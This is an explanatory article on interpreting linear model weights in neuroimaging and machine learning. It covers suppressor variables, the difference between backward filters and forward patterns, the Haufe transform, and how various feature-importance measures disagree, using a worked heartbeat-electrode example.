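# Interpreting the weights of linear models: backward filters, forward patterns and feature importance

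## Linear models, their weights, and why a weight can mislead

A linear model predicts one quantity from several others, called features, by multiplying each feature by a fixed number, called its weight, and adding up the results. A model of house prices might multiply floor area by one weight and the building's age by another. A model that predicts from a brain recording which hand a person is about to move multiplies the voltage at each electrode by a weight. Linear models are common in medicine, economics and neuroscience, and in research on what artificial neural networks represent internally. They take little computation to fit, and their weights are easy to inspect.

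A linear model may give a large weight to a feature that has no relation to the predicted quantity, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Their finding means that the traditional reading of the weights, in which a feature matters if its weight is large and doesn't if its weight is near zero, can be badly wrong. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that people class linear models as "white box" models because they read the weights this way. To address the problem, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into a second set of numbers, which describe how strongly the predicted signal appears in each feature.

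### Variance, covariance and least squares

The problem appears even with two features. Suppose an experimenter wants to track a brain response s that varies over time. One electrode picks up the response plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, so its reading is x1 = s + d. A second electrode picks up only the disturbance, so its reading is x2 = d. Let s and d each average zero.

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Suppose Var(s) = 1 and Var(d) = 4. The standard deviations are 1 and 2, so the heartbeat's fluctuations are twice as large as those of the response it obscures.

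Covariance extends the same idea to a pair of quantities: multiply the deviation of one from its average by the simultaneous deviation of the other, then average the products. The result is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Here s and d are independent, meaning that knowledge of the heartbeat is no help in guessing the brain response, and their covariance is therefore zero. Covariances of sums add up term by term, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. So Cov(x1, s) = Var(s) + Cov(d, s) = 1 + 0 = 1. The other entries follow in the same way, with variances where a row meets its own column:

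| | x1 | x2 | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| x2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Covariance depends on the variables' units. Dividing it by the two standard deviations removes the units and gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. The first electrode's correlation with the response is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the second's is zero. The two electrodes correlate with each other at about 0.89, since the heartbeat dominates both.

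To fit a model, the experimenter needs some recordings for which s is already known. The usual method, least squares, picks the weights that make the average squared error of the predictions as small as possible. With weights w1 and w2 the prediction is w1(s + d) + w2d, and it misses s by (1 − w1)s − (w1 + w2)d. Because s and d are uncorrelated, the average squared error is

(1 − w1)² × 1 + (w1 + w2)² × 4.

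Both terms are zero when w1 = 1 and w2 = −1. With these weights, the model subtracts the second electrode's signal from the first's and recovers the brain response exactly.

Guessing zero every time gives an average squared error of 1. The best model using only x1 has a weight of 0.2 and reduces the error only to 0.8. The best model using only x2 has a weight of zero and doesn't reduce the error at all. The best model using both electrodes reduces it to zero. Its two weights are equal in size, so anyone who ranks the electrodes by weight will rank them equally, and may conclude that the response reaches both places. According to Haufe and colleagues, the weights support only the much weaker inference that the signal is present in at least one of the two channels.

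A suppressor is a feature like x2 that is unrelated to the target by itself but useful because it cancels noise in another feature. Suppose the first electrode reads 3. The response s is then 0 if the second electrode also reads 3, and 2 if it reads 1. So x2 provides information about s only if x1 is also known. Researchers disagree about whether a suppressor should count as important.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain this in causal terms. Signal and disturbance both influence x1, which makes x1 a "collider", and two independent causes of a collider become dependent once its value is known. They contrast the suppressor with a confounder, which correlates with the target because it influences both the target and another feature. A watermark in training images can be a confounder. *cc-Shapley*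 (2026) uses "suppressor" more broadly, for any feature with a path to the target that runs through a collider, including features that have some information of their own.

Suppressors can be measurements from particular times as well as from particular places on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that separates brain activity evoked by a stimulus from baseline activity, using measurements taken before and after the stimulus. Because the change between the two is informative, the classifier may give large weights to both. A reader might then wrongly conclude that brain activity already differed before the stimulus.

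### Large weights, wrong signs and zeros

How large can the weight on a suppressor become? Wilming and colleagues worked this out for a two-class problem in which x1 contains the class plus Gaussian noise and x2 contains only noise. Write ρ for the correlation between the two noises and σ1 and σ2 for their standard deviations. In the best possible classifier, the weights stand in the ratio

w2 / w1 = −ρσ1 / σ2.

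The suppressor has zero weight only if the noises are uncorrelated. Its weight grows as the noise in the informative feature grows and as the suppressor's own noise shrinks, because a fainter copy of the disturbance must be amplified more to cancel it. In the heartbeat example, ρ = 1 and σ1 = σ2, so the ratio is −1, as before.

Under the formula, the suppressor's weight can be positive and can exceed that of the informative feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 on x1 and the same average on x2. The noise variances are 1.02 for x1 and 0.15 for x2, with a covariance of −0.30. The formula then gives a ratio of +2, so the uninformative feature receives twice the weight of the informative one. In their simulated data, the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for x1 alone, 0.04 for x2 alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum. Any other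 ratio would have separated the classes less well, so the large weight on x2 is not a fault in the fit.

A feature that carries the signal can also have a misleading weight. If the second electrode is moved slightly so that it picks up half of the brain response along with the heartbeat, then x2 = 0.5s + d. Now x1 − x2 = 0.5s, and the perfect predictor has weights 2 and −2. The second electrode's weight is negative even though its voltage rises with the response, with a covariance of 0.5. Someone who read the sign as the direction of the effect would report that the response lowers the voltage there.

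An informative electrode can also get a weight of zero. Suppose the original pair is joined by a third electrode that records the response plus unrelated noise of its own, x3 = s + e, with Var(e) = 1. Its correlation with s is about 0.71, which makes it the best single predictor of the three. Least squares still gives it a weight of exactly zero, because x1 − x2 already recovers s without error and x3 could only add noise. Redundancy can have a similar effect. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a fitting procedure may select one of two almost equally informative voxels (small blocks of tissue measured by a brain scanner) and leave out the other.

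A weight also depends on the units of its feature. If an amplifier multiplies the second electrode's reading by ten, so that x2 = 10d, the weight on that reading changes from −1 to −0.1 and every prediction stays the same. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature makes the sizes of the weights comparable, but it does not solve the problem of correlated features.

Ordinary data show both effects. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a worked example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, predicts the logarithm of hourly wages from a 1985 survey of 534 people. Judged by the raw weights, union membership appears to matter most. When each weight is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation, age, experience and education appear to matter most instead. But the weight on age is negative, even though a simple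 plot of wages against age slopes upwards.

The scikit-learn documentation explains that a weight describes the relation between a feature and the target with all the other features held constant. In the first rows of this survey's data, experience equals age minus years of education minus six, and the averages over the whole sample fit that rule to within a hundredth of a year. The weight on age therefore compares people a year apart in age with the same schooling and experience, and there are hardly any such people. In scikit-learn's refits of the model on different portions of the data, the weights on age and experience changed sign, and whenever one was positive the other was negative. Removing age made the weight on experience much steadier.

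### Filters and patterns

The heartbeat example contains two sets of numbers, and much of the confusion comes from mistaking one for the other. The equations x1 = s + d and x2 = d form a forward model, which describes how the measurements arise from the signal by expressing each measured feature as a multiple of the signal plus noise. The multiples, 1 and 0, make up the vector a = (1, 0), which is called the pattern of the signal. Each entry in the pattern gives the strength and direction with which the signal appears in the corresponding feature.

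The formula x1 − x2 is instead a backward model, which computes the signal from the measured features, and its weight vector w = (1, −1) is a filter. Decoders and classifiers are also backward models. Machine-learning researchers often make roughly the same distinction between generative and discriminative models, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) treats the two pairs of terms as equivalent.

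The filter differs from the pattern because it must both let the signal through and block everything else. The heartbeat's pattern is (1, 1), because it reaches both electrodes equally. A filter blocks the heartbeat completely if its weights, multiplied by that pattern and added up, give zero, which means geometrically that the filter is at right angles to the pattern. The filter (1, −1) meets this condition, since 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The signal's pattern, (1, 0), does not, so it would make a poor filter here. If the heartbeat had reached only the second electrode, its pattern would have been (0, 1), the two features would have been uncorrelated, and the best filter would have been (1, 0), the same as the signal's pattern. With many features and several overlapping disturbances, each weight is a compromise between passing the signal and blocking the disturbances, and Haufe and colleagues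 argue that nobody can tell from the weight alone how much of it is due to each.

### Where the distinction came from

Psychologists knew about suppressor variables long before anyone decoded brain recordings. Tzelgov and Henik (1991), in *Suppression situations in psychological research*, trace the concept to Paul Horst, who noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve a prediction because it correlates with the other predictors. Horst called these variables suppressors because they suppress the irrelevant variation in those predictors. Psychologists extended the concept over the next fifty years.

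In brain research, the issue arose because researchers wanted to draw maps. Parra, Alvino and colleagues (2002), in *Linear Spatial Integration for Single-Trial Detection in Encephalography*, trained linear classifiers on electrical and magnetic recordings from the scalp, for instance to predict from 122 magnetic sensors whether a person was about to press a button with the left or the right hand. To find where the useful activity came from, they estimated how strongly the classifier's output appeared at each sensor, instead of plotting the weights. They called the result a "sensor projection", which is now called a pattern. For one person, the map pointed to the part of the sensory-motor cortex that corresponds to the left hand.

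Parra returned to the subject in *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* (2005), which contains almost the same subtraction example as above. One electrode records a mixture of two brain processes, another records only the interfering process, and weights of 1 and −1 isolate the process of interest. In a second example, both electrodes record the same signal with independent noise, and weights of 1 and 1 strengthen the signal. The weights have the same magnitude in both examples, even though only one electrode carries the signal of interest in the first and both do in the second.

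Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work. In their own paper, published in *NeuroImage* in February 2014, they generalized the warning and proved that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, which can be calculated from the weights and the covariances of the data. They also used the example of two users of the same recordings to illustrate how the choice between filter and pattern depends on the analyst's goal.

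One user is a surgeon who has to know where a brain function is located before cutting. Weights could lead the surgeon to remove tissue unrelated to the disturbed function or to overlook tissue that is involved in it. In the heartbeat example, the surgeon needs the pattern (1, 0), which places the response at the first electrode only. The other user is an engineer building a brain-computer interface, a device through which a paralysed patient communicates by brain activity alone. The engineer needs accurate decoding, which requires the second electrode. If the engineer used the pattern as weights, the prediction would be x1, with the whole heartbeat left in it. Its average squared error would be 4, four times the error of guessing zero every time.

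## Deciding which kind of importance is wanted

The surgeon and the engineer both want to know which electrodes are important. For the surgeon it is only the first, and for the engineer it is both. They can both be right, because "important" covers at least four different questions about a feature:

- Association: does the feature, taken by itself, carry information about the target?
- Reliance: does the output of this particular model depend on the feature?
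- Added information: does the feature allow a better prediction when all the other features are already available?
- Causal effect: would changing the feature in the world change the target?

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes such questions exact by defining when a feature is irrelevant. A feature has no association with the target if the two are statistically independent. A model does not rely on a feature if some formula without that feature gives the same output for every input. A feature adds no information if it is independent of the target among cases that agree on all the other features. It has no causal effect if the target behaves the same way whatever value an experimenter sets the feature to.

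They treat a feature's effect on the lowest achievable prediction error as a separate, fifth sense of importance, because it depends on how one measures error. Predicting the target's average given the features minimizes squared error, so a feature that affects only the target's spread doesn't reduce that minimum, even though it adds information about the target.

People with different aims need different definitions of importance, so Raskutti and colleagues do not try to pick a correct one. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, or whether a particular biomarker adds information that the best possible prediction needs. A biomarker can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

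In the heartbeat example, the second electrode has no association with the brain response, but the model relies on it and it adds information. The first electrode has all three kinds of importance. Neither electrode has a causal effect on the brain response. Feeding a current into either electrode's wire would change its reading without affecting the response.

### Several measures on the same two electrodes

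Analysts have many ways to put a number on importance. Here are seven, applied to the model x1 − x2, with Var(s) = 1 and Var(d) = 4 as before:

| Measure | x1 | x2 | Kind of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 | Reliance |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 10 | 8 | Reliance |
| Rise in squared error after removing the feature and refitting | 1 | 0.8 | Added information |
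| Pattern | 1 | 0 | Association |
| Structure coefficient | 0.45 | 0 | Association |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 0.6 | 0.4 | Average of association and added information |
| Change in the brain response when someone alters the reading | 0 | 0 | Causal effect |

Permutation importance, or shuffling, is measured by putting one feature's recorded values in random order and seeing how much worse the unchanged model predicts. If s′ and d′ are values from some other moment, shuffling x1 changes the output to s′ + d′ − d, which misses s by s′ + d′ − d − s. The average squared error is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Shuffling x2 changes the output to s + d − d′, and the error is 4 + 4 = 8. The two heartbeats, which no longer cancel, contribute 8 to each figure. Guessing zero every time would give an error of only 1, so the figures describe how badly this model handles scrambled inputs, not how much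 anyone could learn from either electrode. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package of importance measures, similarly warns that measures based on a rise in error quantify reliance under one particular way of disturbing a feature, not statistical dependence in general.

Refitting gives much smaller numbers because the new model no longer subtracts one electrode from the other. The full model has no error, so the rises in error equal the errors of the one-electrode models given earlier, which are 1 without x1 and 0.8 without x2. Added information can also be measured without refitting, by replacing a feature's value with one drawn from cases that match on the other features. If s and d are Gaussian, this raises the error by 2 for x1 and 1.6 for x2, twice the refitting figures.

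Shapley values come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the method adds the features one at a time, credits each with the extra variance it explains, and averages the credits over all possible orders. If x1 is added first, it explains 0.2 of the variance, and x2 then adds 0.8. If x2 is added first, it explains nothing, and x1 then adds 1. The Shapley values are therefore (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6 for x1 and (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 for x2. All of x2's share comes from the variance it explains once x1 is in the model, but a reader who sees only the 0.4 can't tell x2 from a feature that is modestly associated with the target on its own.

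The pattern, derived in the next section, is closely related to the structure coefficients that psychologists often report for regressions. These are the correlations between each feature and the model's output. The output here equals s, so the structure coefficients are 0.45 and 0. In a least-squares regression, a structure coefficient equals the feature's correlation with the target divided by the correlation between output and target, so structure coefficients rank the features in the same order as their simple correlations with the target. A large weight with a structure coefficient near zero is the usual sign of a suppressor.

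Importance measures also give different results on ordinary data. Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist who predicts daily bicycle rentals from 12 features, such as temperature and season, and finds that shuffling and refitting rank the features differently. They then simulated data in which two features were almost identical and neither was associated with the target or added information about it. A linear model fitted to the data still contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. This term is close to zero as long as the two features match, but shuffling either one breaks the match and raises the error, so both appear important. A feature with a high shuffling score may therefore not even be a useful suppressor.

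Sometimes an analyst can measure one kind of importance and draw a conclusion about another. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, the feature is associated with the target exactly when it has a causal effect on it. They also prove that if a feature is independent of all the others and adds no information about the target beyond what they provide, it is not associated with the target. However, an independent feature with no association can still add information. For example, if the target records whether exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone carries any information about the target, but the two together determine it.

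### How explanation methods treat a suppressor

Haufe, Wilming and their collaborators hold that an explanation should mark a feature as important only if that feature is associated with the target, a requirement that *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) calls the statistical association property. The property is necessary but not sufficient, because a method that has it may still leave out features that deserve credit.

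They defend it by pointing to how people use explanations. A radiologist may reject a sound cancer model because the explanation highlights tissue known to be unrelated to cancer. A scientist may take a highlighted variable for a new discovery. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and a reader who learns that age is "important" will probably conclude that the disease becomes more or less common with age.

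Wilming and colleagues tested popular explanation methods against this criterion by deriving mathematically what each would do in their two-class problem from the previous section. In that problem, x1 = z + η1 and x2 = η2, where the class z is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the noises η1 and η2 have correlation ρ and standard deviations σ1 and σ2. Since x2 is independent of the class, a method violates the criterion if it assigns x2 any importance.

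Several methods use only the model, and for a linear model they roughly return its weights. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input, is equal to the weights. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs at artificial points around one input, recovers them up to a constant factor. The usual version of SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a single prediction and treats the features as independent, gives the suppressor a score of w2x2. All three methods assign importance to the suppressor whenever ρ is not zero.

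Other methods disturb a feature and measure how the accuracy changes. Setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the squared error by w1²ρ²σ1², and shuffling the suppressor raises it by twice as much. With ρ = 0.8, σ1² = 0.8 and σ2² = 0.5, and the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71 and the shuffling scores are 1.91 and 0.51. Shuffling still credits the suppressor, but in this case it scores the informative feature much higher, whereas the two weights are almost equal in size. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change in the input that would reverse the decision, also credit the suppressor, because the shortest path to the decision boundary changes x2.

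A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero. They include the pattern, the marginal plot, which shows the model's average output at each value of a feature, and FIRM (the feature importance ranking measure), which measures how much that average varies. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data. This can't be the whole reason, since a version of SHAP that takes the correlations into account still gives the suppressor some importance. The successful methods all relate the output to one feature at a time and let the other features vary with it as they do in the data. Under that comparison, the best classifier's output doesn't vary with x2. The correlation-aware SHAP averages the result of this comparison, which is zero, with what x2 adds once x1 is known, which is not.

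Wilming and colleagues find that Shapley values of explained variance give the suppressor a non-zero share if the analyst refits the model for each set of features, and a zero share if the analyst divides up the explained variance of the one full model. The heartbeat example shows the same pattern, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 after refitting and 1 and 0 without it. However, Wilming and colleagues' formula gives the suppressor a negative share after refitting, because they scale the weights to a fixed length. With ordinary least-squares weights, an extra feature can't reduce the explained variance, so the share of a pure suppressor is never negative.

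The analysis also undermines a common check on explanations. Researchers often call an explanation "faithful" if removing the features it highlights makes the model predict worse. Removing a suppressor has this effect, so a method that highlights suppressors passes. The check tests for reliance, and passing it is no evidence of association. Scores may also fail to track any of the four kinds of importance. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained deep-learning models to find out what drives importance scores, and concluded that the scores depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is.

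### The case for crediting a suppressor

The opposing view is that a suppressor is important because the model uses it and predicts worse without it. In brain research, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) come closest to defending this view in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. They accept that decoders give weight to features unrelated to the experimental condition, but object to Todd and colleagues' description of such features as confounds because the word makes them sound like contamination. They propose saying instead that the features "provide brain state context". In their view, a decoder's ability to find these features is useful, and the mistakes come from careless interpretation. They point to an earlier study that inferred an influence of fast "gamma" oscillations on the sensorimotor rhythm because the gamma activity helped decoding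 without being related to the condition. That inference also required the strong assumption that the researchers had measured every relevant cause.

Ewald and colleagues write that people who build predictive models are often interested in added information. Some theorists go further and build reliance into the definition of a good explanation. Haufe and colleagues cite the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, under which a feature must get some credit if changing it alone changes the prediction. Changing x2 alone changes x1 − x2, so the axiom requires credit for the second electrode. The statistical association property rules this out, so no explanation method can satisfy both in this example, however much data is available.

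Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear what "using a feature" means here, because the output of x1 − x2 is s, which is independent of the second electrode's reading. Gjølbye and colleagues likewise stress that the subtraction removes the disturbance from the output entirely.

Which kind of importance is wanted depends on what one imagines changing. If the heart beats harder, both readings change together and the output stays the same, which supports Haufe and colleagues. If the second electrode comes loose, only its reading changes and heartbeat contaminates the output, which supports their opponents. An engineer deciding which electrodes to maintain cares about the second case.

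The same ambiguity matters in decisions about people. Suppose a hiring test score is the sum of skill and an effect of group membership, and that skill doesn't differ between the groups. A model that subtracts the group effect recovers skill exactly. Haufe and colleagues point out that a weight on a protected attribute may make the output independent of that attribute in this way. Raskutti and colleagues sort legal and ethical standards of fairness by the kind of importance they rule out. This model satisfies demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the attribute, but fails a standard that forbids any change in the prediction when only the recorded attribute changes. A regulator could therefore wrongly reject the model by using its weights to judge demographic parity, or wrongly approve it by using its pattern to judge the other standard.

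By 2026 the two sides were close to agreement. Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, that regulators and doctors need other things, and that no single explanation can serve them all. They ask researchers to state formally which problem an explanation should solve before designing a method. The two sides still disagree about what "important" should mean by default, on a map given to someone who has not specified a question. Haufe and colleagues' argument seems strong here, because such a reader will usually take "important" to imply an association.

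Their criterion also has a gap. In the example of the two coins, neither coin is associated with the target, so neither can count as important under the criterion, even though the two coins alone determine the target. Haufe and colleagues list discovering interactions between unknown genetic factors among the uses people hope for, and in some interactions no single factor is associated with the target. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they defined importance one feature at a time and left interactions to later work. The gap matters little for linear models, which can't represent such an interaction. Wilming and colleagues also name a difficulty that does affect linear models. A real suppressor will often carry a little of the signal as well, and it is then unclear what score would be correct.

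### From association to cause

Neither association nor added information is a causal effect, but together, with some knowledge of the experiment, they can narrow down the causal possibilities. Weichwald and colleagues worked out how far, distinguishing encoding models, which are forward models that predict each brain feature from the experimental condition, from decoding models, which are backward models that predict the condition from all the brain features. A feature is relevant in encoding if it is associated with the condition, and in decoding if it adds information about the condition to the other features.

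The design of the experiment matters as much as the type of model. In a stimulus experiment the condition comes first, for instance a sound that the experimenter plays at random moments, so brain activity can't be its cause. In a response experiment the brain activity comes first, and the condition is something the person then does, such as pressing a button with the left or the right hand. The rules are as follows:

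| Relevant in encoding? | Relevant in decoding? | Stimulus experiment | Response experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unknown | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| No | Unknown | Not an effect | Not a cause of the response |
| Unknown | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
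| No | Yes | Provides context | Provides context |
| No | No | Neither effect nor context | Neither cause nor context |

In either design, a decoder alone cannot establish causal relationships, as two examples show. If a stimulus affects region 1, and region 2 also affects region 1, then region 2 helps decoding even though the stimulus doesn't affect it. Region 2 is a suppressor, like the second electrode. If instead the stimulus affects region 1, and region 1 passes the effect on to region 2, then the stimulus does affect region 2, but region 2 adds nothing to decoding once region 1 is known.

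Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to recordings from 17 men who had been instructed on a screen either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They measured the strength of the 8–14 Hz rhythm in six sources of brain activity. All six were associated with the instruction, but only two, one in the sensorimotor cortex and one in the visual cortex, added information in a decoder. The rules imply that the instruction affected the other four only indirectly and at least one of these two directly. "Directly" here means only that no other measured source mediated the effect.

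The conclusion about the four indirect sources is less secure than the rules. To call a source irrelevant, the researchers had to treat a lack of evidence for relevance as evidence against it. Their threshold was a p-value (the probability of data at least this extreme if the source were irrelevant) above 0.10, and one of the four sources had a p-value of 0.126. The decoder's accuracy ranged from 53% to 84% across people, where guessing would give 50%, so for some people it may have missed information that was there. The rules also assume that no two causal influences cancel exactly and hide a real connection.

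Patterns belong on the encoding side of this scheme. Weichwald and colleagues welcome converting weights into patterns as an easy way to get an encoding model from a linear decoder, so that an analyst can use the rules that require both models. The conversion relies on covariances, and zero covariance guarantees independence only under further assumptions, such as that all the variables are jointly Gaussian. If that assumption holds and the experimenter randomised the stimulus, a non-zero entry in the pattern identifies an effect of the stimulus.

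In a response experiment, the pattern does not identify a cause. Suppose that activity in one brain region makes the hand move and also spreads to a second region that does not affect the hand. Both regions will have non-zero entries in the pattern for the movement, but stimulating the second would not move the hand. An unmeasured third region that drives both the hand and the measured activity would produce similar entries. Covariance is symmetric, so the pattern contains no information about the direction of influence. In the stimulus experiment, that information came from the experimenter, who chose when to play the sound.

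## Computing the forward-model pattern from the weights

An analyst can compute a pattern from just the model's weights and the data. In the heartbeat example, the weights are 1 and −1, and the covariance matrix of the two electrodes has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying each row by the weights and adding up gives 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 for the first electrode and 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0 for the second. The analyst then divides both results by the variance of the model's output. Here the output is s, which has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The second electrode has a pattern value of 0 even though its weight is as large in magnitude as the first's.

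### The procedure

For any number of features and outputs, the steps are:

1. Centre the data by subtracting each feature's average from its values.
2. Fit the linear model and put its weights in a matrix W, with one row per feature and one column per output.
3. Compute the model's outputs, ŝ = Wᵀx, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped.
4. Estimate the covariances among the features, Cov(x), and among the outputs, Cov(ŝ), from the same cases.
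5. Compute A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹.

This last formula is the Haufe transform. A has the same shape as W, and each of its columns is the pattern of one output. The superscript −1 stands for the matrix inverse, which for a single output just means dividing by the variance. In pseudocode:

```
X = X - column_means(X)          # n cases by features
W = fit_linear_model(X, target)  # features by outputs
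S = X @ W                        # n cases by outputs
cov_xs = X.T @ S / (n - 1)       # equals cov(X) @ W
cov_s  = S.T @ S / (n - 1)
A = cov_xs @ inverse(cov_s)      # features by outputs
```

The code doesn't need to build the full table of feature covariances. Each output is a weighted sum of the features, so Cov(x)W equals the covariance of each feature with each output, which the code can compute directly. For a scan with 100,000 voxels, the full table would have ten billion entries and fill about 80 gigabytes, while the covariances with one output are 100,000 numbers. *Multilayer meta-matching*, which predicts people's characteristics from the strength of connections between brain regions, uses this method to compute the covariance of each connection with the prediction across participants. MNE, a software library for electrical and magnetic brain recordings, has a ready-made class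 that fits a linear model and stores its patterns.

For a logistic regression, ŝ is the weighted sum before the model converts it into a probability. These covariances should use the model's output rather than the true label because, as Gjølbye and colleagues point out, using the label would explain the task and not the model.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula follows from one condition. Write the forward model as

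x = Aŝ + ε,

where ε is the part of the features that the outputs leave unexplained. Haufe and colleagues require ε to be uncorrelated with ŝ. If it were correlated, some of the variation that the outputs can explain would still be sitting in the noise.

Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Cov(x, ŝ) = Cov(x)W on the left and A Cov(ŝ) + Cov(ε, ŝ) on the right. The condition makes Cov(ε, ŝ) zero, so Cov(x)W = A Cov(ŝ), and multiplying by the inverse of Cov(ŝ) gives the formula. Only this A can therefore meet the condition. It always does, because if ε is defined as x − Aŝ, its covariance with ŝ is Cov(x)W − A Cov(ŝ), which is zero.

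The inverse exists only if no output is a weighted sum of the others. Some classifiers for three or more classes break this rule because their outputs always add up to zero, so the analyst has to leave one output out.

Haufe and colleagues prove uniqueness by a longer route, which yields two useful facts along the way:

1. Substitute the forward model into ŝ = Wᵀx. This gives ŝ = WᵀAŝ + Wᵀε.
2. Take the covariance of both sides with ŝ. The noise term vanishes, which leaves Cov(ŝ) = WᵀA Cov(ŝ), so WᵀA must be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
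3. Put this back into the equation from step 1. Now ŝ = ŝ + Wᵀε, so Wᵀε = 0.
4. Because ŝ and ε are uncorrelated, Cov(x) = A Cov(ŝ)Aᵀ + Cov(ε). Multiply both sides by W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹. The noise term vanishes by step 3, the other term reduces to A by step 2, and the formula appears.

Step 2 means that multiplying a filter by its own pattern gives 1, and multiplying it by any other output's pattern gives 0. Checking this is a quick way to find errors in code. Step 3 means that the filters cancel the leftover noise completely. In the heartbeat example, the filter times its pattern is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1, and the filter cancels the leftover noise (d, d) because d − d = 0.

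Here "noise" means only the part of the data that the outputs don't explain, so any disturbance that gets through the filter counts as part of the extracted signal.

### The same pattern from a regression

An analyst can also get the pattern by regressing the features on the outputs, which means choosing the A that minimizes the average squared distance between x and Aŝ. Least-squares errors are always uncorrelated with the predictors, which here are the outputs. The regression therefore satisfies the condition above and gives the same A. Haufe and colleagues credit this approach to Parra and colleagues.

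Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use regression to explain how patterns differ from filters. A pattern comes from separate regressions, one per feature, each with a single predictor, while a filter comes from one regression with all the features as predictors. So a feature's filter weight can change when someone adds another electrode, but its entry in the pattern stays the same as long as the output does.

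The regression also gives the analyst a place to put prior knowledge. If the signal probably reaches only a few features, Haufe and colleagues suggest the lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute entries of A:

minimise the average of ‖x − Aŝ‖² + λ × (sum of absolute entries of A).

With one output, the solution moves each feature's covariance with the output towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero, and then divides it by the output's variance. This removes weak entries and slightly shrinks strong ones. A ridge penalty, which uses squared entries, only rescales the map in Gjølbye and colleagues' version. It replaces Var(ŝ) with Var(ŝ) + λ in the denominator, so every entry shrinks by the same factor.

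A filter and its pattern can differ in sparsity. In the heartbeat example, the filter (1, −1) uses both electrodes, but its pattern, (1, 0), has only one non-zero entry. If the model is forced to use only the first electrode, the filter is sparse, but its output is mostly heartbeat and its pattern is proportional to (1, 0.8). An analyst who believes a signal is localised should therefore put the sparsity penalty on the pattern.

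### How the number of outputs matters

With one output, the formula reduces to

a = Cov(x)w / (wᵀCov(x)w).

The denominator is the variance of the output, a single number, so the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the output. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025), which predicts the strength of spongy bone from its shape, uses this form. It describes the result as an association with the model's score, not as a causal effect or as the change in score that altering the bone's geometry would produce.

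With several outputs, Cov(ŝ)⁻¹ can change the shape of a pattern as well as its size. Suppose a model of the heartbeat data has two outputs, x1 − x2 = s and x1 itself. The second output gives x1 directly, and x2 = x1 − s, so the pattern for s is now (0, −1), although it was (1, 0) when s was the only output. The −1 correctly describes how x2 changes when s rises and x1 stays constant, which requires the heartbeat to fall by the same amount. Patterns for correlated outputs are therefore hard to read for the same reason as ordinary weights, because each entry describes a change with everything else held constant. To find where one output appears, the analyst should compute its pattern by itself. When the outputs are uncorrelated, both calculations give the same answer.

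If there are as many outputs as features, W is a square matrix. When it is also invertible, the outputs determine the features exactly, there is no leftover noise, and A is the inverse of Wᵀ. This often happens in independent component analysis, which splits a recording into as many statistically independent sources as there are channels. In the heartbeat example, suppose the two outputs are x1 − x2 = s and x2 = d. Then

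Wᵀ = [1, −1; 0, 1] and A = [1, 1; 0, 1],

with semicolons separating the rows. The columns of A are (1, 0) for the brain response and (1, 1) for the heartbeat, which are the patterns from the original equations.

With fewer outputs than features, W has no inverse. Haufe and colleagues warn that the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a standard substitute, does not give the same result as the forward-model pattern. For a single filter, the pseudoinverse is the filter divided by the sum of its squared weights, which here is (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying the filter by this gives 1, as a pattern requires, but it is still the misleading weight map at half the size. Subtracting (0.5, −0.5) × s from the features leaves s/2 + d at both electrodes, so half of the brain response remains in the "noise". The pseudoinverse fails because it depends only on the weights, while the pattern also depends on how the features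 vary together.

### A Gaussian example

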